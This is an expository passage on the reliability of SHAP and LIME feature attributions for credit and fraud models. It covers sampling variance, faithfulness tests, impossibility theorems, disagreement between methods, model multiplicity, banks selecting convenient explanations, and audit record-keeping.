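Both the groups that Kernel SHAP samples and the background rows that the analyst draws are random. To measure the effect, Hwang and colleagues explained the same model's predictions for the same cases five times, each time with a new sample of 100 background rows, and compared every pair of runs. On Give Me Some Credit, a data set of borrowers with ten features, the top feature for a neural network differed in 42.9% of the comparisons. On the much smaller German Credit data set, it differed in 4.4%.

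The attributions moved only slightly. The rankings probably changed because several features had similar attributions, so a small shift could reorder them. A bank that stores the numbers might see little difference between two runs, but a customer who gets a list of the main reasons could see different reasons.

Most of the variation on Give Me Some Credit seems to come from the background rows, because the calculation covered all 1,024 groups of its ten features. When 1,600 background rows were used instead of 100, the share of comparisons with different top three features fell from 49% to 19%. On a diabetes data set with eight features, using every training row reduced that share to about zero. For neural networks on German Credit, which has 16 features and therefore 65,536 groups, the share was still roughly 9% to 13% with the full training data.

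Hwang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a German Credit applicant whom the network rated a bad risk with 94% probability. In one run, the top three features were the credit amount, existing credits and the length of the loan. In another, they were savings, the checking account and credit history. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features ranked in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

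One way to make the runs agree is to condense the training data into a small set of typical cases using K-Means, a clustering method. This makes the explanations stable but changes the baseline against which SHAP compares the prediction. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those of the full-data explanation in 89% of comparisons when the baseline used K-Means, and in 6% when it used randomly drawn rows.

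Hwang and colleagues also tested random forests and gradient boosting, but explained every model with Kernel SHAP or another sampling method. Their results for tree models therefore do not apply to Tree SHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues say has "zero estimation variability".

*Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (Uddin and Aziz, 2026) measured how consistent feature rankings were across samples of transactions, which is a different question from the one above, though the study appears to confirm that point. Uddin and Aziz trained several models on 590,540 online transactions. They drew 30 samples of 200 test transactions each, ranked the features by importance in each sample, and compared the rankings using Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical and 0 when they show no agreement.

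| Model | SHAP method | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient boosting (XGBoost) | Tree SHAP | 0.99 |
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | Deep SHAP | 0.50 |
| Transformer | Gradient-based SHAP | 0.51 |
| Graph network | Kernel SHAP | 1.00 |

The samples contain different transactions, so a low W can reflect real differences between them as well as noise in the method. A high W shows that the global ranking is stable, but is little evidence about the explanation of any one transaction. The graph network got a perfect score, but Kernel SHAP ranked 64 internal values that the network had computed, not the original features, so an investigator could not read a reason from them. Uddin and Aziz also ran Kernel SHAP on the recurrent network, and the resulting feature ranking had a correlation of only 0.49 with the one from Deep SHAP. As with LIME, a file therefore has to name the variant of SHAP that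 was used.

Tree SHAP doesn't randomly sample groups of inputs, so the analyst doesn't need to fix a seed or check whether enough samples were drawn. Its default form also needs no background sample, because the trees already store the training counts. The marginal option does use background rows, so its attributions can change if the analyst draws new rows at random.

Hwang and colleagues found that, on their two small data sets, retraining the model with a new seed generally changed the explanations more than drawing a new background did. Tree SHAP cannot remove this variation, so a bank still has to keep the original model. It also has to record the Tree SHAP setting and, for the marginal version, the background rows.

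## Do the scores show what the model relied on?

An explanation's faithfulness is how closely it matches what the model computes. A bank that keeps its settings and background rows can reproduce its SHAP values exactly, but those values may still misrepresent what the model relied on. Checking SHAP or LIME scores for faithfulness is difficult because the bank doesn't already know how much its model relied on each feature, so it has nothing to compare the scores with.

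### Testing without a known answer

Some researchers test explanations on models simple enough to read, as Ribeiro and colleagues did with models that used at most ten words. Success on such models is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate for a model with hundreds of trees. Other researchers test explanations on the complex model itself by removing some features and measuring how much the output changes. Comprehensiveness is the change in output after removing the k features that the explanation ranks highest. Sufficiency measures how close the output stays to the original when only those k features remain.

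In the loan model, SHAP ranked debt first when it compared the refused applicant with someone who had no marks. Debt also comes first whether we remove each factor or keep only that factor. Removing the debt lowers the score from 70 to 20, while removing the missed payment lowers it only to 40. Keeping only the debt gives a score of 30, and keeping only the missed payment gives 10.

But removing a feature means replacing its value, and these figures take the replacement values from the no-marks applicant, who was also SHAP's baseline. If they came from an applicant whose only mark was high debt, removing the debt would change nothing. The test therefore depends on the choice of baseline, as does the explanation it is supposed to check.

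Uddin and Aziz used both measures on their fraud models, with 5, 10 and 15 features. With five features, SHAP's explanations of the recurrent network did little better than a random choice of features. They cite a review by Zafar and Wu, which found that over 80% of papers on explaining fraud detection judged explanations by how well the model predicted fraud, which doesn't test the explanations. Another study they cite found that common faithfulness measures can be about 30% off their expected values.

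### Three claims in one number

SHAP gave the missed payment 15 points. A reader can take this score as a claim about the model, about what would happen if the input changed, or about the world.

SHAP's value of 15 for the missed payment is correct as a claim about the model, because it is the average over all orders of adding the features, but it doesn't predict what happens when the missed payment is removed. Removing it lowers this applicant's score by 30, and would not change the score of an applicant without high debt.

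Whether missed payments cause default is a separate question. People who lose their jobs may miss payments and later default, in which case the missed payments are a symptom of the job loss. An applicant could also repay a bank loan with money borrowed from a relative. If the credit report then no longer showed high debt, the score would fall from 70 to 20, although the applicant would owe as much as before.

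Even the direction of a change can be wrong. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, give the example of a model with one input:

output = 2 − (x − 1)²

If x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, so SHAP attributes +2 to x. An output of 2 is the maximum, and any change to x would lower the output. But this person might try to raise x further, because it is above average and its attribution is positive.

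Kumar and colleagues also consider a model that multiplies independent inputs, each with an average of zero. For inputs of 10 and 1, the output is 10 and SHAP attributes 5 to each. Yet adding 1 to the larger input raises the output by 1, while adding 1 to the smaller input raises it by 10.

### Correlated inputs and impossible applicants

Marginal SHAP fills in missing features without regard to the ones already present. Suppose a credit model uses debt, income and the ratio of debt to income. An applicant owes 10,000 and earns 40,000, so the ratio is 0.25. To see what happens without the ratio, the software may replace it with another person's ratio of 0.8 and keep the debt and income the same, a combination no applicant could have.

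Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that is the product of two others. Varying the three separately creates impossible combinations that the model never saw in training, so its outputs for them reflect how it happens to extrapolate. These outputs are still averaged into the attribution. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this weakness by building models that discriminated illegally on realistic cases but behaved differently on the unrealistic ones that Kernel SHAP generates, so that the explanations made the models look fair.

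The conditional version avoids impossible applicants, but it has a different problem with correlated inputs. Suppose a shorter loan formula is 10 + 20D + 30DM, where half of the customers have high debt (D = 1) and half, independently, have a missed payment (M = 1). An applicant with both gets a score of 60, while the average is 27.5. The bank then buys the same payment record from a second agency and adds it as another column.

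| Features in the explanation | High debt | Missed payment | Second copy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 21.25 | 11.25 | – | 32.5 |
| With the copy | 22.5 | 5 | 5 | 32.5 |

Every customer's score is the same as before, but the missed-payment column's attribution has fallen by more than half, and the two copies together get less than the single column did. If the original column were a sensitive feature, such as sex, and the copy were an innocent-looking feature that always matched it, two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers depending on which columns they included.

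The marginal version of SHAP gives zero to a feature the model never uses, but it also runs the model on combinations of values that no real applicant could have. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the marginal and conditional versions a catch-22. In lending data, where many features overlap, reading the attributions of related features as a group seems safer than relying on the exact figure for any one of them.

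### Opposite models with the same attribution

Independent features would not solve everything. Imagine two models that use only debt, and a baseline of five customers. The applicant owes 10,000.

| Debt | 2,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 14,000 | 18,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in model A | 20 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 30 | 40 |
| Score in model B | 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 20 | 40 |

Both models give the applicant 50 points, 10 above the average, so SHAP attributes 10 points to debt in both. If the applicant reduced the debt to 6,000, the score would fall to 40 in model A and rise to 60 in model B. Nobody can tell from the attribution which model the bank is using.

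Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that such pairs exist very generally. Their main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up exactly, as Shapley's efficiency axiom requires. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The theorem applies to SHAP, which has both properties, but not to LIME, which isn't complete.

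The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around the applicant's value, and the baseline includes values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about.
- The class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the applicant with piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model near the applicant, such as "the score rises with debt" and "the score falls with debt". Sensitivity and specificity are the probabilities of recognising each description when it is true, taken for the least favourable model that fits it. The theorem states that

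specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A coin flip scores 0.5 on both, and no rule based on the attribution can improve on that trade-off. The proof works like the table above. Bilodeau and colleagues take any behaviour near the applicant and any attribution, then construct a model with that behaviour and that attribution by adjusting its outputs further from the applicant.

This worst-case result doesn't show that SHAP usually gets the direction of a feature's effect wrong. Bilodeau and colleagues so also calculated how often this happens on average in a simple family of one-feature models with randomly drawn coefficients. The sign of the attribution disagreed with the model's slope for between a quarter and half of these models.

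They then ran experiments on five tables of data, including one on credit approvals, and three sets of images. For each data set, they trained ten neural networks and explained 20 test cases per network. To find the right answers, they moved one feature up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the outputs. In almost all the experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing, both at telling whether to raise or lower a feature and at picking out the features the output was sensitive to. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tables, but all the methods were close to guessing on images.

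The experiments are more worrying for lenders than the theorem because they used real data and ordinary training. However, the networks were small, and the experiments didn't include boosted trees. The second assumption also doesn't hold for tree models, since their outputs change in steps. Many lenders also use monotonicity constraints, which can ensure, for example, that more debt never lowers the risk score. Such a constraint would exclude both models in the table, but the bank would then know the direction from the constraint, not from SHAP.

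### Irrelevant features with large attributions

Logic offers a stricter test of what a decision depended on. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, look for sets of features whose values guarantee a prediction, whatever values the other features take. Each set is minimal, so removing any feature from it would lose the guarantee. They call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

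For the refused loan, high debt and the missed payment form the only such set, so the short credit history is irrelevant to the refusal. SHAP gave it 10 points because the bank applied SHAP to the score. If the bank instead applied SHAP to the decision, coded as 1 for refusal and 0 for approval, the short history would get zero.

Changing the output that SHAP explains does not always help. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, discuss this model with two features:

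| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

In the top row, feature 1 alone guarantees the output of 1, and feature 2 is irrelevant. If all four combinations are equally likely, the average output is 0.75, so SHAP has 0.25 to divide between the features. It assigns all 0.25 to feature 2 and nothing to feature 1.

The calculation is correct. If feature 1 joins first, the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1. If it joins after feature 2, the expected output falls from 1.25 to 1, so the two effects cancel. The converse of the dummy player axiom does not hold, so a feature with an attribution of zero may still determine the output.

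*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* extends the example to continuous models. To see how common such cases are, Marques-Silva and Huang went through all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes-or-no features, each with 16 possible combinations of inputs. They again treated these combinations as equally likely.

| Result | Functions where it occurred at least once | Share of all cases |
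|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature got a nonzero attribution | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature got zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| An irrelevant feature ranked first | 1.9% | 0.2% |

The shares of functions look alarming partly because a function counts even if the problem appears in only one of its 16 cases. The shares of cases better indicate how often a single explanation would mislead, and an irrelevant feature very rarely ranked first. Neither column gives a rate for credit models, because most of these functions are arbitrary patterns of zeros and ones, while risk in a credit model usually rises or falls fairly regularly with a feature. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones with any number of yes-or-no features, but it doesn't show how often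 this happens.

### What one explanation reveals about other applicants

People who receive an explanation often use it to draw conclusions about other cases, such as what the model would do with a similar applicant. Günther and colleagues examined when this is justified. Their framework starts with a class F of models that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. Knowing the output for a case narrows F to F_predict, the models that give this output. The explanation narrows it further to F_explain, the models that also give the same explanation.

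By their definition, an explanation is informative for samples of n cases if

P( F_explain on S is a strict subset of F_predict on S ) > 0

S is a random sample of n cases, and "on S" refers to the sets of outputs that the models can produce for those cases. The condition requires a positive probability of drawing a sample for which some model in F_predict gives outputs that no model in F_explain can match. A method is informative for the class F if, for every model in F and almost every case, the condition holds for all sample sizes above some number N. An earlier version of the paper defined this differently, based on how well a class of models can fit random labels.

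Suppose a model scores applicants on debt alone. An applicant who owes 10,000 scores 50, and SHAP attributes 10 of those points to debt, so the average score is 40. If the recipient also knows that the model is a straight line and that the average debt is 5,000, they can work out the whole model from the explanation. The score must be 30 points plus 2 for every 1,000 of debt.

If the model can be a tree of any depth, the recipient learns nothing about the scores of a sample of other customers. A deep enough tree can reproduce any scores for them in tiny steps and adjust its output everywhere else to keep the average at 40. Günther and colleagues proved this for marginal SHAP with any number of features, provided the data can fall anywhere in the space of possible inputs. SHAP becomes informative when the tree's depth is limited.

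The positive result guarantees only that the explanation rules out some pattern of outputs. Its proof also uses a sample at least as large as the number of leaves the tree may have, which can be 64 at depth 6 and over a billion at depth 30. The theorem covers only single trees, so it doesn't show whether the guarantee holds for a boosted model that adds up hundreds of them.

If the class has no limit on complexity, the negative results hold for any finite number of explanations, so explaining many of a model's outputs is not enough to understand it with certainty. Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some conclusions probable.

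A counterfactual explanation states a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. If it gives the smallest such change, it is informative even for very complex models, because every smaller change must leave the decision as it was. The search methods used in practice do not guarantee the smallest change.

### The case for SHAP

SHAP divides the difference between an output and a baseline according to four stated axioms. Its exact versions do this correctly, and none of these results contradicts that. Many of the counterexamples show that people want to know something else, such as which features guarantee the decision or what would happen after a small change.

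Attributions do have a clear meaning for some models. In an additive model, which sums a separate function of each feature, marginal SHAP gives each feature exactly its own contribution minus its average contribution. Kumar and colleagues, who are among SHAP's sharpest critics, accept that Shapley values match the common intuition about importance when a model is linear and its features are independent. Günther and colleagues nevertheless classify SHAP as uninformative for additive models whose feature functions can be arbitrarily deep trees. An attribution can accurately account for one applicant's score without giving reliable information about anyone else's.

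Researchers have also proposed repairs. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) keeps Shapley's rule but changes how groups of features are valued. In the version that Létoffé and colleagues describe, a group is worth 1 if it guarantees the prediction and 0 if it does not. For the refused loan, every group that contains both debt and the missed payment is worth 1. The corrected scores are 0.5 for debt, 0.5 for the missed payment and 0 for the short history, which matches their roles in the refusal. In general, a feature's corrected score is zero exactly when the feature is irrelevant.

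But the corrected values add up to 1 instead of the difference between the model's output and the baseline output. They are also never negative, so they don't show whether a feature pushed the score up or down. For complex models, checking every possible input takes too long, so the software, nuSHAP, checks only a sample. A group of features that seems to guarantee the prediction in the sample may not do so for other inputs.

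Létoffé and colleagues compared the rankings from SHAP and nuSHAP on ten data tables and a set of handwritten digits. They used rank-biased overlap, which is 1 when two rankings match and gives most weight to the top places. The average was 0.84 on a small data set about iris flowers, but below 0.1 on one of the larger tables and zero on the digits. They take this as evidence against SHAP. The results show at least that the two definitions of importance lead to very different rankings in practice, so a bank has to decide which one it needs.

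### Tests on consumer-lending models

Evidence from realistic credit models is more encouraging, at least for some tools. In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) report a study by the US research nonprofit FinRegLab and Stanford researchers. Seven technology companies applied their explanation tools to the same four credit models, and the researchers added a set of open-source tools, which included SHAP, according to a short paper of the same title from the same study.

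The four models were a logistic regression, a simple neural network with a few features, a gradient boosting model and a complex neural network with hundreds of features. Four of the companies also supplied their own models. All the models used a leading credit bureau's records of real borrowers, which covered 2009 to 2017 and were representative of US consumers.

For each rejected applicant, the tools had to identify the features behind the decision. Blattner and colleagues then checked whether the model also tended to reject other applicants with similar values on those features. In another test, they changed the identified features in a favourable direction and measured how far the predicted probability of default fell. They compared this fall with the effects of changing randomly chosen features and of changing features closely correlated with the identified ones.

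Some tools passed both tests, because the features they identified lowered the predicted risk by more than either comparison group did. Others did no better than the correlated features, or even the random ones. The good tools tended to work well on both simple and complex models, but the gap between the best and worst tools was wider on complex models. Blattner and colleagues did not set out to rank products, so their overall findings do not establish how well SHAP or LIME in particular performs. The findings do show that a lender can test a tool on its own model, and should, because a poor tool may be no better than chance.

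Beating randomly chosen features is a weak test, less demanding than beating closely correlated ones. Nobody knew the right answer, so the researchers could compare the tools only with each other and with these benchmarks. The credit bureau also withheld the full descriptions of some features, so the researchers couldn't test whether the tools would lead to sensible reasons in a letter to a customer.

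They also could not establish that the named features caused defaults. An attribution may also reveal little about the effects of changing the model. Some companies named the features that contributed most to differences between demographic groups and recommended dropping a few of them. Dropping them did not make the models significantly fairer, and it made their predictions significantly worse. Automated methods that built fairness into the training gave better results.

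### Which uses remain

The theorems rule out some common uses of SHAP when nothing limits how complex the model can be. Even if debt has a large positive attribution, a bank can't safely tell an applicant that reducing their debt will help. An auditor can't conclude from an attribution of zero for sex that the model ignores it. Neither can work out from one applicant's explanation how the model would treat the next applicant.

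Some of these uses become reasonable when recipients know more about the model. If they know that it is additive, or that the bank has limited its depth or how steeply its output can change, they can draw conclusions that the attributions alone would not support. Günther and colleagues recommend giving recipients this information with the explanation.

The theorems do not affect the use of SHAP or LIME to find leads. An analyst who sees a large attribution for a postcode can investigate further, and a false lead wastes only some time. The analyst can also use SHAP to describe how an applicant's score differs from that of a stated baseline, as long as nobody reads the result as advice.

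Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering questions about changes by running the model again with different inputs. This takes many runs when many features can change together. In one of their examples, with ten features and a model whose output cannot change too steeply, detecting a small effect with over 90% sensitivity takes roughly 20,000 runs. Testing a single proposed change takes only one. For example, running the loan model without the missed payment shows that the bank would have approved the refused applicant.

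## What happens when explanation methods disagree?

A bank that runs both LIME and SHAP on the same refusal can get two different main reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied how often explanation methods conflict and what people do about it. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and financial services. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree.

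### Measuring disagreement

Nearly all the interviewees thought it made no sense to compare attribution values directly, because LIME's coefficients and SHAP's shares measure different things. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs. One recalled a loan denial where a bankruptcy counted towards the denial under one method and against it under another.

Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures, which the loan model can illustrate. With a narrow weighting, LIME gave the refused applicant 50 points for debt, 30 for the missed payment and 10 for the short history. SHAP gave 0, 30 and 10 for the same features when the baseline was an applicant whose only risk factor was high debt. The first four measures use each method's top k features, and k is 2 in this example.

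| Measure | What it calculates | LIME and SHAP on the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that appear in both lists | 0.5 |
| Sign agreement | Share that appear in both lists with the same sign | 0.5 |
| Rank agreement | Share that appear in both lists at the same position | 0 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of all pairs of features that both methods put in the same order | 0.33 |
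| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | −0.5 |

These scores are poor, yet both explanations describe the formula correctly. A negative rank correlation is therefore no proof that either method has failed.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four methods based on a model's gradient. They used two datasets: German Credit, which covers 1,000 loan applicants and has 20 features, and COMPAS, which covers 4,937 criminal defendants and has seven. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient boosting model and a neural network on each dataset. They drew enough samples for the explanations to stabilize, so variation between runs probably explains little of the disagreement.

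For the neural network on COMPAS, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Disagreement was sometimes stronger on German Credit, perhaps because its 20 features can be ordered in many more ways than the seven in COMPAS. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of their top 11 words at the same position. But on photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90.

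Some of these measures are strict. If two features with almost equal attributions swap places, rank agreement can fall as much as it would after a major change. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with less strict measures. Their neural network on German Credit also classified only 64% of test applicants correctly, so it poorly represents a model that a bank would use.

Later studies of lending data found milder disagreement. In *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (2025), the SHAP variants all had the same top ten features on German Credit, and LIME shared six of them. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) used 32,581 loan applications and a model that combines four boosted tree models with a neural network. SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but only one of their top three. LIME's top feature, owning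 a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Pratama and Tseng averaged SHAP over 100 applicants and LIME over 50, which may explain part of the disagreement.

On this evidence, the two methods mostly agree on which features belong on a long list but often disagree on their order. The order matters to a bank that gives customers only the top few reasons for a decision.

### How practitioners choose

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people, about half of them from the interviews, pairs of conflicting explanations for the COMPAS network. Participants who saw a disagreement chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time when it was an option, and one of the gradient methods only 7% of the time. The most common reason for choosing a method was its theory or how recently it had been published (33%), followed by a better match with intuition (32%) and the view that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%). Intuition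 is a poor guide to choosing an explanation, because explanations are most useful when they reveal something unexpected about the model.

Fourteen participants had seen explanation methods disagree in their own work. Seven chose between them by personal rules, such as using a favourite method or the best-documented software, and five had no clear way to choose. Only two suggested measuring which explanation was more faithful. The paper's headline finding that 86% of practitioners use ad hoc rules or are unsure is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

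Measuring faithfulness seems the better approach, but it requires choosing a metric, and *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* points out that there are so many that users are left unsure how to proceed. Averaging the methods doesn't solve the problem either. Pratama and Tseng built their system to average SHAP and LIME scores, then concluded that when two rankings disagree on order, their average merely reflects how the scores were scaled. Krishna and colleagues recommend deciding what the explanation is for and then choosing the method that best serves that purpose.

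Agreement between methods does not guarantee that an explanation is right, though users may take it as a sign that it is. *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement as a practical indicator of robustness. But *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models to make explanation methods agree more, so developers can produce agreement on purpose. LIME and Kernel SHAP can also share a fault, since both may query the model about applicants who could not exist.

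### Equally accurate models with different reasons

The reasons given for a decision can also differ because the models themselves differ. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) uses Black, Raghavan and Barocas's definition of model multiplicity, under which models can be equally accurate at a task but differ internally.

Take again the bank where half of the customers have both high debt and a missed payment, and the other half have neither. It could use either of these models:

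- Model A: risk score = 10 + 60D
- Model B: risk score = 10 + 60M

Models A and B give each customer the same score as each other, either 10 or 70, so they are equally accurate and refuse the same people. The average score is 40, and for a refused customer, marginal SHAP attributes the 30 points above average to debt in model A and to the missed payment in model B. Both explanations are correct, so the reason a customer is given depends on which model the bank happened to keep. Conditional SHAP would again split the points equally between debt and the missed payment. That would hide a difference between the models, because a new applicant with a missed payment and no high debt would get the loan under model A but be refused under model B.

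Bordt, Finck and colleagues found a similar case in real data (*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, 2022). They trained a linear regression and a random forest on diabetes records. The two models agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even for a patient who got the same prediction from both.

Random variation in training can be enough to change which features an explanation ranks highest. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained groups of 100 neural networks that differed only in random elements, such as their starting weights or the order of the training data. They then compared the top features for pairs of similarly accurate networks that put a case in the same class. On tabular data, varying the starting weights generally reduced the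 overlap most. Having more equally good networks did not necessarily mean more disagreement about the top features. The experiments used speech, digit and waveform data rather than loan data, and did not test LIME or SHAP. Apicella and colleagues also caution that different attributions do not prove that two networks work differently.

Pratama and Tseng's results on loan data are more reassuring. Each pair of their five component models shared an average of 8.6 of their top ten features, and the loan grade and the size of the loan relative to income were in the top three for all five. The choice of explanation method changed the overall ranking more than the choice of model did. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared 27 similarly accurate models of wine quality, and LIME gave the same top feature for all of them. The models may all have relied on that feature, but SHAP's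 rankings varied more, so LIME may also have missed some differences between the models.

Because of multiplicity, a customer who reapplies after the bank has retrained its model may be refused again for different reasons, even if each explanation is correct for the model that made the decision. The bank can estimate how likely this is by training several versions of the model and counting how often the main reason changes.

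### When the explainer has an interest in the outcome

A developer looking for errors wants the most revealing explanation. A bank facing a complaint may prefer one that is hard to contest. Bordt and colleagues call these cooperative and adversarial contexts, and argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for adversarial ones:

1. A complex model has no single true reason for an output, so every explanation method depends on choices.
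2. The bank makes these choices. It selects the method, the settings, the baseline data and the model itself.
3. Many combinations are defensible, and they can produce different explanations.
4. The bank can therefore choose an explanation that suits it without falsifying anything, and an outsider can't show that the choice was wrong.

In experiments, four methods produced markedly different explanations of the same boosted tree model for one person in an income data set. In the German Credit data set, each applicant had more than 100 different counterfactual explanations. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) examined 92,000 counterfactual explanations and found that a malicious user can include or leave out particular features by choosing among them. A firm can also produce explanations that hide a model's reliance on a protected trait. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022),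 in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, conclude that post-hoc explanations are often useful but cannot be the only guarantee of fair outcomes.

Bordt and colleagues worked with public data sets, so their results don't show how often firms select explanations to suit themselves. But their argument doesn't depend on how often they do. An applicant who cannot rule out that the bank chose a convenient explanation has little reason to treat it as evidence, even if the bank was honest.

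The argument is weaker when someone other than the bank controls the choices. If an auditor fixes the method, settings and baseline before any complaint arises, the bank can't adjust the attribution case by case. There is still no single true reason, but the attribution has a definite meaning, such as the difference from the average approved applicant.

However, the bank still chooses the model. If it knows the auditor's method during development, it can compare several equally accurate models and keep the one with the most convenient explanations. Günther and colleagues cite research showing that developers can build models whose explanations always look harmless. An auditor can limit this by choosing the method only after the bank has handed over the finished model.

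An auditor with access to the model can check whether the bank's explanations match it. Bordt and colleagues argue that such an auditor no longer needs the explanations and should test the decisions directly, for example by comparing outcomes between groups on independently chosen data. This is convincing for discrimination, which shows up across many cases. It is less convincing for a single refusal by a model with hundreds of features, because the auditor needs some idea of which inputs to change, and attributions can suggest candidates. Bordt and colleagues accept that an auditor's tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as the auditor designs and runs them. They therefore object mainly to the bank's control over the explanation, which does not rule out an auditor using SHAP or LIME.

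An auditor who also has the source code and training data can look for manipulation and retrain the model to see whether the explanations change. But if the bank's model performs well, it is hard to argue that the bank should have used another model just because that model would have produced different explanations.

Publishing all the settings achieves less, because outsiders learn which choices the bank made but not how many others it tried first, and they can't repeat the calculation without the model. Publishing them is more useful if the bank commits to the settings in advance and applies them to every refusal, since a baseline that suits the bank in one case may not suit it in the next. The bank could also report the main reason under several reasonable baselines. If debt is the main reason under all of them, the applicant has less cause to suspect that the bank picked a baseline to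 get that result.

### What a stored explanation needs

An auditor can check an old explanation only by repeating the calculation. For that, the bank has to store:

- **Model version:** the trained model itself, with the code that prepares its inputs.
- **Inputs:** the applicant's values as the model received them, after any conversion or filling of gaps.
- **Output:** whether the explanation concerns a probability, a score or the final decision.
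- **Method and software version:** the exact variant and all its settings.
- **Baseline:** the actual rows, because "200 training cases" does not identify them.
- **Seed:** for any method that draws random samples.

The form of the inputs matters because an explanation can represent the same debt as an exact amount or as a range. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) studies this kind of change separately from each method's own noise, and warns that the recipient of an explanation cannot tell a meaningful difference from an artefact.

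Pratama and Tseng kept their models, data preparation and results, fixed the random seed, and listed the software versions, including SHAP 0.45 and LIME 0.2. This let them recompute their figures and find that the top five features accounted for 67% of the total attribution, not the "almost 75%" given in an earlier draft. However, the individual scores from the original experiment had not been kept, so they had to use a cruder test than the standard one to judge whether one model was better than another.

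If software turns the attributions into a letter, the bank should also store the letter and the software's version. Pratama and Tseng had a small language model write the reasons for its assessment of a high-risk applicant, using settings that always produce the same text from the same prompt. The text said the applicant's age, income and loan purpose raised the risk, although the attributions showed all three lowering it. It also left out the largest factor, the loan amount. An auditor could reproduce this text exactly, including its errors.

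## Can a person use an explanation to find a wrong decision?

A developer may read an explanation to learn whether the model has a flaw that affects many cases, while an employee handling a complaint reads one to learn whether a single decision was wrong. Experiments provide some evidence that LIME helps with the developer's task, but very little that LIME or SHAP helps with the employee's.

### Finding a flaw in a model

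The researchers who introduced LIME deliberately built a bad image classifier to see whether people would notice. They trained it to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture contained snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Two predictions were wrong, one for a husky in snow and one for a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, both before and after seeing LIME's explanations. The number who trusted it fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25.

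Some of this change may have come from looking at the pictures twice, since there was no comparison group that did so without explanations. The flaw was also unusually easy to see once LIME had highlighted the snow. The students were judging the classifier as a whole rather than its individual predictions. The classifier relied on the presence or absence of snow in all ten pictures, including the eight it got right, so the explanations did not show which animals it had misidentified.

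The same researchers asked online workers to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity from texts about atheism. One was 94% accurate on the standard test data but only 57% accurate on new web pages, because it relied on details such as email headers. The other was 89% accurate on the test data and 69% accurate on the web pages. After seeing explanations for a few documents, most workers correctly chose the second classifier, although the first had scored higher on the test data.

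Flaws are harder to see in tables of data. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that used 1994 US census data to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used plots from an additive model. The researchers had built six common problems into the task. For example, they had changed the ages of a tenth of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, which made the predictions spike at that age.

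On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, a problem they could see without an explanation tool. Four noticed the problem with age, and only one noticed that three differently named job categories all meant federal employees. Even so, participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user tested the ages separately, found the same pattern as in the SHAP plot and concluded, "All's good!", but the test and the plot agreed because both used the same corrupted data.

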